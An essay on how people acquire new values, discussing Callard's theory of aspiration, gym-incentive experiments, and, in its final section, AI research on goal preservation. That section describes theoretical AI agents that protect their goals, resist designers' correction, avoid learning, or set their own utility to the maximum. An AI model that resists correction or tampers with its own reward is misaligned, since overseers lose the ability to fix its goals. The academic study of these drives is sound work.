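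Callard's clearest case of working out an old value comes from Jean Hampton. A teenager wanted to be a clown, but his parents disapproved, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, got an MBA and became an investment banker. One day he realized that he might die without ever going to clown school, and he quit. Hampton sees him as the author of his own life. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn, since he had known what he wanted all along. The runner is nearly his opposite, because nobody was keeping him from running and he had no early love of it to go back to.

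### Reaching a new value for old reasons

Callard's dilemma conflates two ways in which a new value can follow from old ones. A person's old values can give her good reason to *try to acquire* the new value, and they can also *commit* her to it. The runner's liking for fresh air and his wish to enjoy his evenings gave him reason to try to love running. But they didn't commit him to valuing control over his own fatigue, because a man could care about air, quiet and enjoyment, see no value in such control, and still be consistent.

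The first step of the dilemma is about valuing something as a means. If the runner had valued running only that way, he would have stopped caring about it as soon as a park bench offered the same benefits. Instead, he gained a second end that his old ends didn't commit him to.

Callard might reply that the runner was then merely lucky. He was partly lucky, since it seems never to have occurred to him that he might enjoy controlling his fatigue. But he was looking for something to enjoy in running, and he looked for it by running, so finding it was also something he did. Similarly, a woman who goes into the woods to pick mushrooms doesn't know where she will find them or what kinds they will be, but she doesn't find them merely by luck, as she would if she came across them on her way to work.

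This gives Katsafanas an answer to the dilemma. The runner's existing values made it rational to search, and running gave the runner something new to value.

Callard rejects a similar view, which she calls "piecemeal". On that view, a person does many separate things for ordinary reasons, such as listening to an opera because she has promised herself chocolate, and these actions add up to a new value she was never aiming at. Callard is right that this leaves out most of what the music student is doing. But the runner was aiming at a new love of running, even if he could describe it only roughly.

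The answer works less well for the music student. A man who only wants to enjoy running gets what he wants whatever he finds to enjoy in it, even if that is overtaking slower people. Jane wants to appreciate what is good about music, so she would not be content to discover that she loved the chandeliers in the concert hall. Only some of the pleasures she might find there are the right ones. She needs a standard for telling which, and by her own account her present taste is not good enough to be one.

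### Letting the later self set the standard

Callard restates the dilemma as two requirements on how the self that does the changing relates to the self that results. The *continuity requirement* is that the standards for one self depend on the standards for the other. The *novelty requirement* is that the later self has at least one value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values.

These conflict only if the later self must always depend on the earlier one. Callard proposes that in aspiration the earlier self depends on the later one. The music lover's love of music is new because it doesn't derive from what she valued as a student. But the two selves are connected, because the student's clumsy efforts count as good or bad according to how closely they approach the music lover's appreciation.

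Callard illustrates this kind of dependence with a dispute about intentions and actions. A sort of Kantian thinks that an action is good because the intention behind it is good. An Aristotelian thinks that good actions come first. On this view, a good character disposes a person to perform good actions, and a good intention is the kind that such a character produces. The two disagree about whether actions get their goodness from intentions or intentions get theirs from actions. Callard has the same kind of disagreement with philosophers who think that people shape their later selves by their earlier values.

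She accepts that the earlier self can have authority over the later one. As with Holton's resolutions, a smoker's careful decision to quit can reasonably bind him when he craves a cigarette. But an aspirant has no such authority over the person she hopes to become, because she sees her own present judgment as the one that needs improving.

The philosopher Otto Neurath imagined sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea, without ever bringing it into dock. Philosophers often apply the image to character, because a person has to use some of her values to revise the others and can't step outside them all. The image can seem to imply that she can only repair the values she has, not gain a new one.

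Callard answers that Neurath's boat, unlike Theseus's ship, can become something different. Theseus's ship is supposed to stay the same as its planks wear out, so a new plank must be roughly the size and shape of the old one. The only requirement for Neurath's boat is that the people on board do the rebuilding. They could gradually turn a rowboat into a trireme (an ancient warship with three banks of oars) or even an airplane.

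This shows that a person who has to start from her present values can end up with quite different ones, but not that her later self sets the standard. The sailors might build a trireme because at every stage they wanted to go faster and could see that a longer hull and more oars would help. Katsafanas could describe the runner in the same way. Callard's aspirants are more like a crew who have never gone fast and only suspect that it is good in some way. They might learn from the finished ship which changes were improvements, but they can't use it as a guide while they are building.

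### A standard that does not exist yet

Callard holds that the student's later, fuller grasp of music makes her present, incomplete grasp a good reason, even though the later grasp causes nothing in the present. Callard argues that this must be possible, because people do create themselves and no other account of how they do it escapes Strawson's dilemma. This argument fails if another account also escapes the dilemma.

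Suppose Jane dies in the third week of her class, before she has come to love music. Her efforts were surely as sensible as those of a classmate who lived and came to love it, and her teacher could truthfully have said that she was listening better each week. If the standard had to come from an actual later self, Jane would have had no standard.

Callard could appeal to the person Jane would have become, but Jane might have become any of several people, including a snob who likes to be seen at concerts. The right one is presumably the Jane who appreciates what is good about music. If we pick her out that way, the standard seems to come from the value of music.

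Callard calls this alternative the "value gambit". She replies that music guides an aspirant only in a peculiar way. An aspiring listener who pinches herself to stay awake is responding to the value of music only because she is on the way to listening without having to. So even if we say that music guides her, we have to mention her later appreciation to explain what she is doing. Callard adds that it doesn't matter much whether we speak of the self or the value, since she understands a self in terms of what it values.

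She is right that the pinching makes sense only in relation to real listening. But that listening could just as well be someone else's. The adults around Callard's child can tell whether she has said "spaghetti" correctly without waiting for her to grow up. Jane's teacher already loves music and can compare Jane's listening with her own.

On this view, the music would set the standard for both Jane's early efforts and her later love. Strictly speaking, this fails the continuity requirement, because neither self sets the standard for the other. But that requirement was meant to rule out random changes, and a change guided by music isn't random. In *Aspiration*, a review of the book, Hartman (2019) describes the solution to the dilemma in a way that fits this view. He says a student can have a partial and inadequate grasp of music's value and complete it through her own efforts, and he doesn't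 mention the authority of a later self.

The standard might instead be Jane's present idea of the listener she wants to be. Christine Korsgaard holds that a person acts rationally only when her action expresses her own mental activity, and one might conclude that any standard guiding Jane must already be in her mind. Callard replies that a person can grasp a standard incompletely and expect to grasp it better, and that Jane grasps music in this way. But Jane's present idea can allow for its own correction, because she can aim to hear *whatever good listeners hear in this music* before she knows what they hear.

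Callard would object that Jane can't leave the matter to good listeners the way a patient leaves her cure to a doctor, because the patient only has to get better, while Jane has to come to understand music herself. Jane does have to do this herself, but that doesn't show that her later self supplies the standard for doing it.

The later self is harder to replace when there are no experts. Callard writes that people can't comprehend the value of their child's life before they have the child. Other parents can tell a couple what it is like to love a son or daughter, but nobody can tell them what is lovable about a person who doesn't exist yet. The couple themselves, years later, may be the only people who could have the fuller view. Running is different because many other people had already found out what there was to enjoy in it.

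### Whether anyone can use the later point of view

L. A. Paul has raised a different difficulty, that people often can't take up the point of view of the person they will become. The symposium with Katsafanas's review also included Paul's *Aspiring to be rational* (2021), Kraut's *Critique of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2021) and a "Response to Critics" by Callard. Callard and Paul discussed their disagreement on Phi Beta Kappa's podcast *Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Reason in Moments of Transformation* after sharing a prize for philosophers with contrasting views.

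On the podcast, Callard says that someone acquiring a value wants to judge herself from the point of view of the person who has it, because by her present standards she might be "too easily satisfied". Paul agrees that people very much want to do this, but she thinks they can't in some of the biggest decisions, such as whether to have a child. To decide, they build a mental model of each possible life, assign it a value and choose the best. If the experience would change how they see the world, their model of it may be worthless, and they fool themselves if they rely on it.

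Callard accepts much of this. Someone choosing between a new car and a vacation can list the pros and cons, because her fundamental values will stay the same either way. Callard finds it a little absurd that Charles Darwin made such a list about marriage, noting that it would restrict his travels. She thinks aspirants are rational partly because they know that they don't know what they are doing. They ask for advice, and they feel insecure and even ashamed.

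This seems sensible, but it doesn't answer Paul. A standard can apply to someone who can't use it, as a marking scheme applies to a student who has never seen it. So Callard may be right that the later self's view determines whether the aspirant is doing well. But a student who can't see the marking scheme has to decide what to write some other way. In the same way, the aspirant has to rely on what is available to her now, such as her humility and her advisers.

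Later in the conversation, Callard limits the authority of later selves. The host asks about people who, while healthy, refuse in advance to be kept alive in intensive care and then feel differently once they are there. Paul says it is unclear which self should be in charge. Callard answers that always deferring to the later self would deprive people of a kind of autonomy, and that people can sometimes exercise authority over their future selves.

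So a later self doesn't have authority just because it comes later. The aspirant presumably differs from the patient in that she has *learned* something, while he may only have changed his mind. But to say she has learned something, we again have to refer to a value that was there to be learned.

### When there is nothing there to learn

Callard accepts that there must be such a value, so she thinks nobody can aspire to be a gangster. She explains in her chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* that people can't learn what isn't there. But this also applies to people who make honest mistakes.

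Suppose a woman spends five years learning to detect a quality that her friends admire in very old wines. A blind tasting then shows that neither she nor her friends can tell these wines from cheap ones, and that the quality was imaginary. She thought she was aspiring, but on Callard's view she wasn't, because there was no value for a later self to grasp more fully. Yet in her first year she had the same kinds of hopes and evidence as someone learning to appreciate a real quality. Wolfson suggests that Callard may have been "working towards an illusion" in developing her theory of aspiration.

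Callard could distinguish between having a reason and acting reasonably. Williams's man has no reason to drink the petrol, but he isn't foolish to drink it if it came out of a gin bottle. Similarly, the woman had no reason to study those wines, but she was reasonable to try. This is a good reply, but it makes her effort reasonable because of what she had at the time, which was her friends' testimony and some faint impressions of her own. If that is enough for her, it should be enough for Jane. The value of music would then explain why Jane succeeds, but not why it was reasonable for her to try.

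The runner took less of a risk because he could hardly have been mistaken about enjoying running, though he might have overestimated how many of his evenings it was worth.

*Self-Creation and Responsibility* also argues that people are responsible for having good values to the extent that they acquired them by aspiring. Hartman objects that this gives people too little credit. Someone who becomes more virtuous by following a plan based on her current values is a standard example of a person responsible for her character. But she is a self-cultivator, so on Callard's account she isn't responsible for the improvement.

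Likewise, if the runner was a self-cultivator, he would deserve no credit for his love of running, even though he set out to acquire it and kept at it through many unpleasant runs. That is hard to believe, because his love of running seems to be his own doing if anything is, whether or not he understood beforehand what he would come to love.

Callard's distinction better describes how much a person understands at the start, which is a matter of degree. The runner falls in the middle. He would be closer to the music student if he had set out to love running because he suspected it was worth loving, rather than because he wanted to enjoy it.

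| | Understood beforehand | Not understood beforehand | Was the value understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gym-goer** | Why health is good, and how exercise serves it | Perhaps how pleasant exercise can be, though her plan doesn't depend on it | Yes |
| **Runner** | Why air, a clear head, a challenge and enjoyment are good | What he would come to enjoy in running, such as control over his fatigue | In part |
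| **Music student** | Why she would like a good grade, and that people she respects love music | Most of what is good about music | Only faintly |

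## What experiments show about acquiring a taste for exercise

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a person who takes up exercise for other reasons can come to enjoy the exercise itself, as Katsafanas did. Economists have come closest to testing how often this happens. They paid people to exercise, stopped paying them, and counted how often they still turned up.

### Paying people to go to the gym

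*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two such experiments with students whose fees already covered a campus gym. In the first, at the University of Chicago, 120 students got a handout about the benefits of exercise. A control group of 40 had no further requirements. The other 80 got $25 for going to the gym once within a week, and half of these were then offered $100 to go eight more times over the next four weeks. Card swipes at the gym door recorded the students' visits before and after.

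One worry about this design is that the extra money itself might have given students more free time. In the second experiment, at the University of California, San Diego, all 156 students who finished received the same $175 for coming in to have their weight, waist and pulse measured. To get it, some also had to go to the gym once in the following month, and others eight times.

The table shows average visits per week before the experiment and after all requirements had ended.

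| | Control | One visit | Eight visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicago** | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 1.24 |
| **San Diego** | 0.81 → 1.10 | 0.62 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 1.46 |

In both places, weekly attendance rose by about two-thirds of a visit more in the eight-visit group than in the control group. The difference showed little sign of shrinking during the follow-up, which lasted 7 weeks for the Chicago students and 13 weeks in San Diego. The San Diego group also lost a little weight while the control group gained some, which suggests that they really were exercising more.

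The whole gain came from students who had been going less than once a week. Of these, 12 of 27 in Chicago and 26 of 49 in San Diego became regulars, going at least weekly. A single visit did much less, so unfamiliarity with the gym wasn't the only obstacle. Charness and Gneezy suggest that repeated visits carry some people past a threshold, as Becker and Murphy's theory allows. But about half of the infrequent visitors never became regulars, and some of those who did might have done so anyway, since infrequent visitors in the San Diego control group also started going more.

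The San Diego students left many of their required visits until the last week of the month, and attendance dropped sharply the week after. Most of them probably weren't looking forward to exercise at that point.

### Whether the effect lasts

Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, projection bias, and habit formation in gym attendance*, used a similar payment scheme and asked people to predict how often they would go to the gym once it ended. People expected to go much more often than they did. Acland and Levy also reported that the payments produced a lasting increase in attendance, which participants had not foreseen. They attributed this failure to *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will be like one's present ones.

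The *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* showed that this result depended on wrongly reported estimates. The correct estimates do not confirm any lasting increase, so participants were right not to expect one. Gneezy, whose own experiments had found such an increase, accepted the comment for publication. Had the result held, it would have interested anyone wondering whether to try to love running, because it suggested that people underestimate how much they can change. A separate and less encouraging finding is that people overestimated their future attendance.

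In 2021, a team led by the behavioral scientist Katy Milkman published a much larger experiment. It involved 61,293 members of the American gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, according to Kish at Carnegie Mellon University. The team tested 54 four-week programs of reminders, emails and small rewards. In a simple one described by CBS News, people planned their workouts, got a text message half an hour beforehand and earned points worth about 22 cents per visit. It raised attendance by 9 percent. Offering about 9 cents more for coming back after a missed workout made it more effective.

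Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that 45 percent of the programs increased weekly visits while they were running, by between 9 and 27 percent. Only 8 percent, or about four programs, had a measurable effect afterward. By the usual standard of statistical significance, two or three of 54 ineffective programs would be expected to seem effective by chance. However, a few cents per visit for four weeks is a much weaker incentive than $100 for eight visits. The participants had also already joined a gym, so many of them may have had less room to change than Charness and Gneezy's infrequent visitors.

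More recent work supports the less hopeful picture. *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives* reports that, across meta-analyses, the effects of incentives have typically declined three months after the incentives end, with only sporadic evidence that they last. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* cites a meta-analysis in which only 4 of 18 studies found benefits after the program ended. It also describes 3,835 relatively inactive users of a health app who became more active during a week when exercise earned double points. Within three weeks, half of them had relapsed. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the points helped the other half, some of whom may have been about to become more active anyway.

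Most people who exercise more for a reward seem to return to their old habits when it stops, but paying people to exercise can have lasting effects. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review of six workplace studies, includes one in which people got $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. In the long term, the share of nonmembers using the gym was 3.6 percentage points higher than in the control group. Among people who were already members, the difference was 9.3 points.

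### Making exercise more pleasant

Unlike a runner who is paid, the runner who plays dance music makes the run itself more pleasant. In 2011, researchers at a university in the northeastern United States tested a version of this with audiobooks.

They divided 226 students and staff into three groups. The first could listen to gripping novels of their choice, such as *The Hunger Games*, only at the gym, because the iPods holding them stayed in a locker there. The second had the novels on their own iPods and were encouraged to listen only while exercising. The third got a $25 bookstore gift card. Everyone received the same encouragement to exercise.

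In the first week, the control group averaged 0.94 gym visits per person, and the locker group averaged about 0.48 more, an increase of 51 percent. The advantage then shrank by about 0.07 visits each week and averaged 0.31 over the seven weeks before the gym closed for Thanksgiving. The group that had to enforce the rule themselves did less well, and their advantage over the control group in those seven weeks was too small to distinguish from chance.

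After Thanksgiving, the locker group went to the gym slightly less often than the control group. The researchers suspect that people lost interest in the novels during the break. If so, they had been going mostly for the novels, and few had come to like exercise enough to go as often without them. This fits Bruxvoort's warning that music may only create an association between running and something pleasant. But the experiment is a weak test of whether people can come to love exercise. The locker group averaged fewer than eight visits in those seven weeks, and someone who exercises about once a week may never get fit enough for it to become much easier.

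This experiment did measure enjoyment, but only on the first day, when everyone completed a 30-minute workout and said how much they enjoyed it. People who listened to a novel were somewhat more likely to call the workout enjoyable, but the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. Within the locker group, those who had enjoyed the first workout more got a bigger boost from the program.

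The researchers also emailed weekly questions about enjoyment, which might have shown whether people were coming to like their workouts. So few people answered that the researchers didn't analyze the results.

At the end, the researchers offered participants a chance to win an iPod with a novel on it, and asked how much they would pay to have it kept at the gym for a month instead of taking it home. About 61 percent would pay something for this restriction, and the average was $6.91. This is roughly what Callard's listener does when she arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out. But someone can want help getting to the gym without caring whether she ever enjoys being there.

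### When rewards reduce interest

Rewards could also make people like an activity less, for a well-known reason. If a woman who plays the piano for pleasure starts getting paid for it, she may come to think of it as something she does for money, and stop playing when the payments end.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies of how extrinsic rewards affect *intrinsic motivation*, which is roughly wanting to do an activity for its own sake. In a typical experiment, some people get a reward for working on a puzzle and others do not. The researchers then leave each person alone with the puzzle and other things to do, and measure how long she keeps working on it when no reward is available.

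People returned to the activity less if they had received a reward for doing it (by 0.40 standard deviations), for finishing it (0.36) or for doing it well (0.28). A difference of 0.40 means that the average person who got a reward returned to the activity less than roughly 66 percent of unrewarded people did. Rewards also lowered people's ratings of how interesting the activity was, but by smaller amounts, 0.15 for doing it and 0.17 for finishing it. Praise and other positive feedback increased motivation.

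The harm is associated with rewards that are tangible and that people expect in advance. Paying someone for each gym visit fits both conditions.

Researchers have disputed how seriously to take the effect since Deci first reported it in 1971. A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found it to be minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) say in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that this meta-analysis was seriously flawed. Their critics pooled the experiments again and still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general.

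In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) accuse their critics of confusing *locus of control* with *locus of causality*. Locus of control is about whether a person thinks the outcome depends on what she does, while locus of causality is about whether she sees herself as the source of her action. A student who gets $100 for eight gym visits knows that earning the money is up to her, but she may still feel that she is going because someone is paying her. On Deci and his colleagues' theory, that feeling is what weakens her intrinsic motivation.

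Rewards posed less risk to the runner than to the pianist, because the runner began by detesting running and had no interest to lose. Charness and Gneezy similarly point out that among students who had never used the gym, attendance could only stay the same or rise.

If gym payments do reduce interest, they should do so most in people who already go regularly. In San Diego, regulars who had to make eight visits later went 0.20 times a week less than before, while regulars in the other two groups went more. But the eight-visit group had only 11 regulars, and the difference was at most marginally significant. Acland and Levy saw no sign that their payments reduced existing motivation, and in the workplace study, people who already belonged to the gym gained more than those who didn't. So there is little evidence from gyms that payment discourages people who already exercise.

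The runner's early dislike would protect him only until he started to enjoy running, because payment could then weaken his interest. If the laboratory results apply to exercise, someone paying him to run should stop paying at about that point, and the adult in MacIntyre's story should stop offering candy once the child begins to like chess.

The fresh air and the clear head are different because nobody offered them to the runner to get him to run. The music student's chocolate is a less clear case. She chose the reward and gives it to herself, so it may not make her feel controlled by someone else, but she could still come to see listening as something she does for chocolate.

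### Attendance without desire

Even people who keep going to the gym may not have come to want exercise. Charness and Gneezy use "habit" in the economists' sense, in which past exercise makes present exercise worth more to a person. Psychologists usually mean a tendency to do something more or less automatically in familiar circumstances. A woman who sets out for the beach on a Saturday and finds herself driving to the office has a habit in this second sense, but she doesn't want to go to work. A student who goes to the gym every Tuesday after chemistry might also be going automatically, without wanting to exercise.

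The student might also keep going because she has made a friend there, likes how she looks, or finds that exercise now hurts little enough to be worth doing for her health. In each case her card would record the same visits as if she had come to love exercise. Ending the payments removes only one extraneous reason to go and leaves the others in place.

People who quit are hard to interpret too. A student might come to enjoy lifting weights a little, but not enough to make up for the walk across campus. She would have acquired some desire for exercise itself, even though her attendance fell back to zero.

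Researchers could separate habit from desire by seeing what people do when their surroundings change. A student whose habit depends on walking past the gym after chemistry should exercise less when she goes home for the summer, while a student who wants to run for its own sake will probably look for somewhere else to run. Charness and Gneezy couldn't check this because their permission to collect data ended with the academic year. Even a student who ran all summer might be doing it for her health, so researchers would also have to ask what she enjoyed about running, or see whether she would run when it did little for her health.

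*Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members* used a questionnaire to measure the strength of people's exercise habits. In an exploratory analysis of about 60 members, habit strength did not improve predictions of how often people went to the gym once the researchers had accounted for how well members stuck to exercising. That isn't surprising, since sticking to exercise and going to the gym are closely related. The analysis also can't show whether people with strong habits wanted to exercise.

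None of the gym experiments shows that anyone came to want exercise for its own sake. Some people probably did, given how many say they love running. But we can't tell from the experiments how many of the new regulars were like Katsafanas and how many were just used to going.

### What the experiments mean for the philosophical views

The gym experiments fit Katsafanas's explanation fairly well. For some people, a month of visits seems to have changed the balance of reasons enough to keep them going without pay. But the experiments don't show whether exercise became less unpleasant or people discovered new pleasures in it, as Katsafanas did. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about discomfort and enjoyment separately, every few weeks.

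The results also fit the economists' view, since attendance records can't distinguish a student who got fitter from one who acquired a new taste.

The experiments are harder to apply to Callard's view, because the participants mostly weren't trying to acquire a new value. In Chicago, the recruiting materials didn't mention exercise. If some of these students ended up loving the gym, Callard could say that the change happened to them, as it did to the chess-playing child. If none of them did, it wouldn't follow that someone like Jane was irrational to try to love music. Attendance records can't settle whether Jane needs a proleptic reason, because that question is about what justifies her effort.

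Evidence like this matters to a person deciding whether to try, since the runner's wet evenings were worth it only if running was likely enough to get easier. About half of Charness and Gneezy's infrequent visitors became regulars, but this doesn't show that they found exercise easier, and other programs have had much less lasting success. Acland and Levy's participants also went to the gym less than they had expected. A sensible runner might therefore lower his first estimate of his chances and see how he feels after a couple of months.

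Wolfson's view suggests an experiment that none of these studies included. If people go further into an activity because they partly grasp its value, then among people who rarely exercise, those who already like something about the exercise itself should be the most likely to continue after the payments stop. Researchers could ask participants what they like about exercise before the first payment, and separate a liking for the effort or the movement from a wish to lose weight. If people who liked nothing about exercise at the start came to love it just as often, a partial grasp would seem less important, at least for exercise.

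## Whether an agent judging by its present values would deepen a desire

A runner might learn from better experiments how likely she is to come to love running, but she would still have to decide whether she wanted to love it. If she decides by what she cares about now, she may have a reason to leave her desires alone, because with different desires she would spend her time differently. Much of the detailed work on this problem comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), since a machine that can rewrite its own program may be able to change its goals directly.

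### The argument for keeping one's goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers do something to prevent it. He represented an agent's goals by a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) explains that a single number is useful because a machine that plays both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other.

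The usual example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine it considering a switch to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. If it wanted thumbtacks, it would make thumbtacks instead, so it will probably keep its old goal. *Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change because changed goals would serve them worse.

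*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* goes further, concluding that an entity that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never choose an action it predicts will alter that function. "Never" is too strong, as some of the cases below show, but the argument has two important conditions. The agent has to foresee the change and judge it by the goals it has now.

### Ten free hours

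An invented example shows how this might apply to a person. A woman has ten free hours a week for reading and running. Reading is worth 3 points an hour to her. Running is worth 4 points for each of the first three hours and 1 point for each hour after that, minus 3 points an hour for discomfort. Even her first hour of running nets only 1 point, so she reads for all ten hours and gets 30 points.

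Suppose training would remove the discomfort and leave everything else as it was. She would then run for three hours and read for seven, for a total of 12 + 21 = 33 points. Now suppose training would also make her passionate about running, so that every hour of it was worth 5 points to her. She would run for all ten hours and get 50 points by her new values. By her present values, ten comfortable hours of running are worth only 12 + 7 = 19 points.

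| | What she does | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | Reads for 10 hours | 30 | 30 |
| **Discomfort gone** | Runs for 3, reads for 7 | 33 | 33 |
| **Passionate** | Runs for 10 | 19 | 50 |

An agent who judges by her present values should welcome the loss of discomfort but refuse the passion, even if she had to give up nothing to get it.

However, losing the discomfort may be a case of growing skill, like those the economists describe, rather than a change in her desires. She could dislike discomfort as much as ever and have less of it. Suppose instead that her desire did deepen mildly, so that each of her first three comfortable hours came to be worth 5 instead of 4, and nothing else changed. She would still run for three hours and read for seven, and by her present values this would still be worth 33. She therefore has no objection to deepening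 her desire that much, but no reason to go to any trouble over it.

One might also object that 19 is too low. Most people care now about whether they will enjoy their lives later, and the passionate runner enjoys hers a great deal. If the woman now gives 2 extra points to any hour spent on something she is passionate about, the passion is worth 19 + 20 = 39 to her, and she should accept it. Anything over 1.4 extra points an hour would be enough. So her refusal makes sense only if she cares much more about reading and running than about loving whatever she is doing. Katsafanas, who wanted to enjoy running, was probably not like this.

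### Which values score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and a step *k* steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as the present one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

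They define three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if changing its goals would not affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that it would act differently if its goals changed.

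The woman with ten free hours could be any of these. The last column below shows how she would score the passion, compared with 33 for just losing the discomfort.

| | Values used to score the future | Choices expected in the future | Score for the passion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | Later | Either | 50, if she foresees running for ten hours |
| **Ignorant** | Present | Those of her present self | 33 |
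| **Realistic** | Present | Those of her later self | 19 |

The ignorant woman scores the passion at 33 because she imagines she would still run for three hours and read for seven. She is therefore indifferent to becoming passionate, and she might become passionate by accident.

The theorems follow the same pattern. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1, because its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest any plan can reach. In one example, a machine designed to win at chess finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. It then has no need to win, and in the worst case it might care only about surviving to keep receiving that score. Similarly, a thoroughly hedonistic woman who could deepen her desire to run would want to take just as much delight in everything else, including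 staring at a wall.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. The agent predicts the same actions either way, so it has no reason to avoid a harmful change.

Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent begins by choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the *original* utility function. To see why, suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would choose worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so adopting this successor has strictly lower expected value than staying the same. An agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

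This still allows some changes. A realistic agent may rewrite its program to run faster. It may even change its utility function if its actions would still be just as good by the old one, as with the woman whose first three hours of running come to be worth 5 instead of 4.

The theorem also doesn't show that a rational agent has to be realistic. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since they are defined as maximizing it. Someone who thinks the later self's values should count can accept the proof but will reject the definition as an account of rationality.

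Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If designers give one the wrong goals, it will resist correction. If they intend its utility function to improve as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Callard's music student similarly thinks her present taste needs correcting, but a realistic agent with only that taste to go by might skip the class.

But some goals leave room for learning. Miller and colleagues consider an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The agent can find out whether the conjecture is true and act accordingly without changing its utility function. Similarly, a student who wants to hear *whatever good listeners hear* could learn a lot about music while keeping that goal.

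### When present values favour new ones

The main theorem also assumes that the world's responses to the agent do not depend on how the agent has modified itself, and that the agent's utility function does not depend on the modifications themselves. Both assumptions often fail for people.

Others may treat an agent differently if they can see what it cares about. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that promises to reward a woman named Alice if she is nice to it. Alice foresees that the AI will have nothing to gain by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice would be nice, and the AI would achieve its original goals better, even after rewarding her.

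An ultimatum could have the same effect. In Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt that goal as well. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximizer should obey.

According to Miller and colleagues, most cases of this kind meet three conditions. The agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to better results by the old one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so it would probably keep its goals.

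The woman with ten free hours could meet all three conditions. Suppose a running club admits only people who truly love running, and friendship with its members is worth 15 points to her now. Becoming passionate is then worth 19 + 15 = 34, slightly more than the 33 she gets with her mild desire. The passion is worth acquiring only if the members can detect pretence, because otherwise she would do better to run for three hours, pretend to love it, and get 33 + 15 = 48.

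Another exception arises when an agent has a preference about its own utility function. Miller and colleagues credit this exception to Omohundro, and it is probably more common among people. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness and can't understand people who value frivolity. Giang doesn't want to give up his preference for seriousness, but he would like to care about it slightly less and about frivolity slightly more. He feels sure this would happen if he spent more time with his friend Gail.

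Giang has a second-order desire, as Katsafanas did when he wanted to want to run. If the woman gives 15 points to being someone who loves running, the passion again scores higher, 34 to 33. She is still judging by her present values, but those values include a view about what her values should be.

Callard would ask where the 15 points came from, and the arithmetic doesn't explain that. But it does show that goal preservation is a poor objection to most deliberate attempts to deepen a desire. People who try this usually want to have the deeper desire, and the theorem doesn't cover agents who want that.

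### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation is meant to work for any goal, however strange, so it can rely only on means-rationality.

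In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. They think she is never means-irrational, because by the time she turns down the cake, eating it is no longer her goal.

A common view of means and ends, the *wide-scope* interpretation, gives them some support. It holds that rationality requires only that a person's ends, intended means and beliefs about means fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that someone who intends an end but not the means she believes necessary can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Critics object that these options don't seem equally rational, but the one that looks worst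 is giving up the belief, not the end.

The obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says that not pressing the button is irrational *when she decides not to press it*, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping her goal is a necessary means to that.

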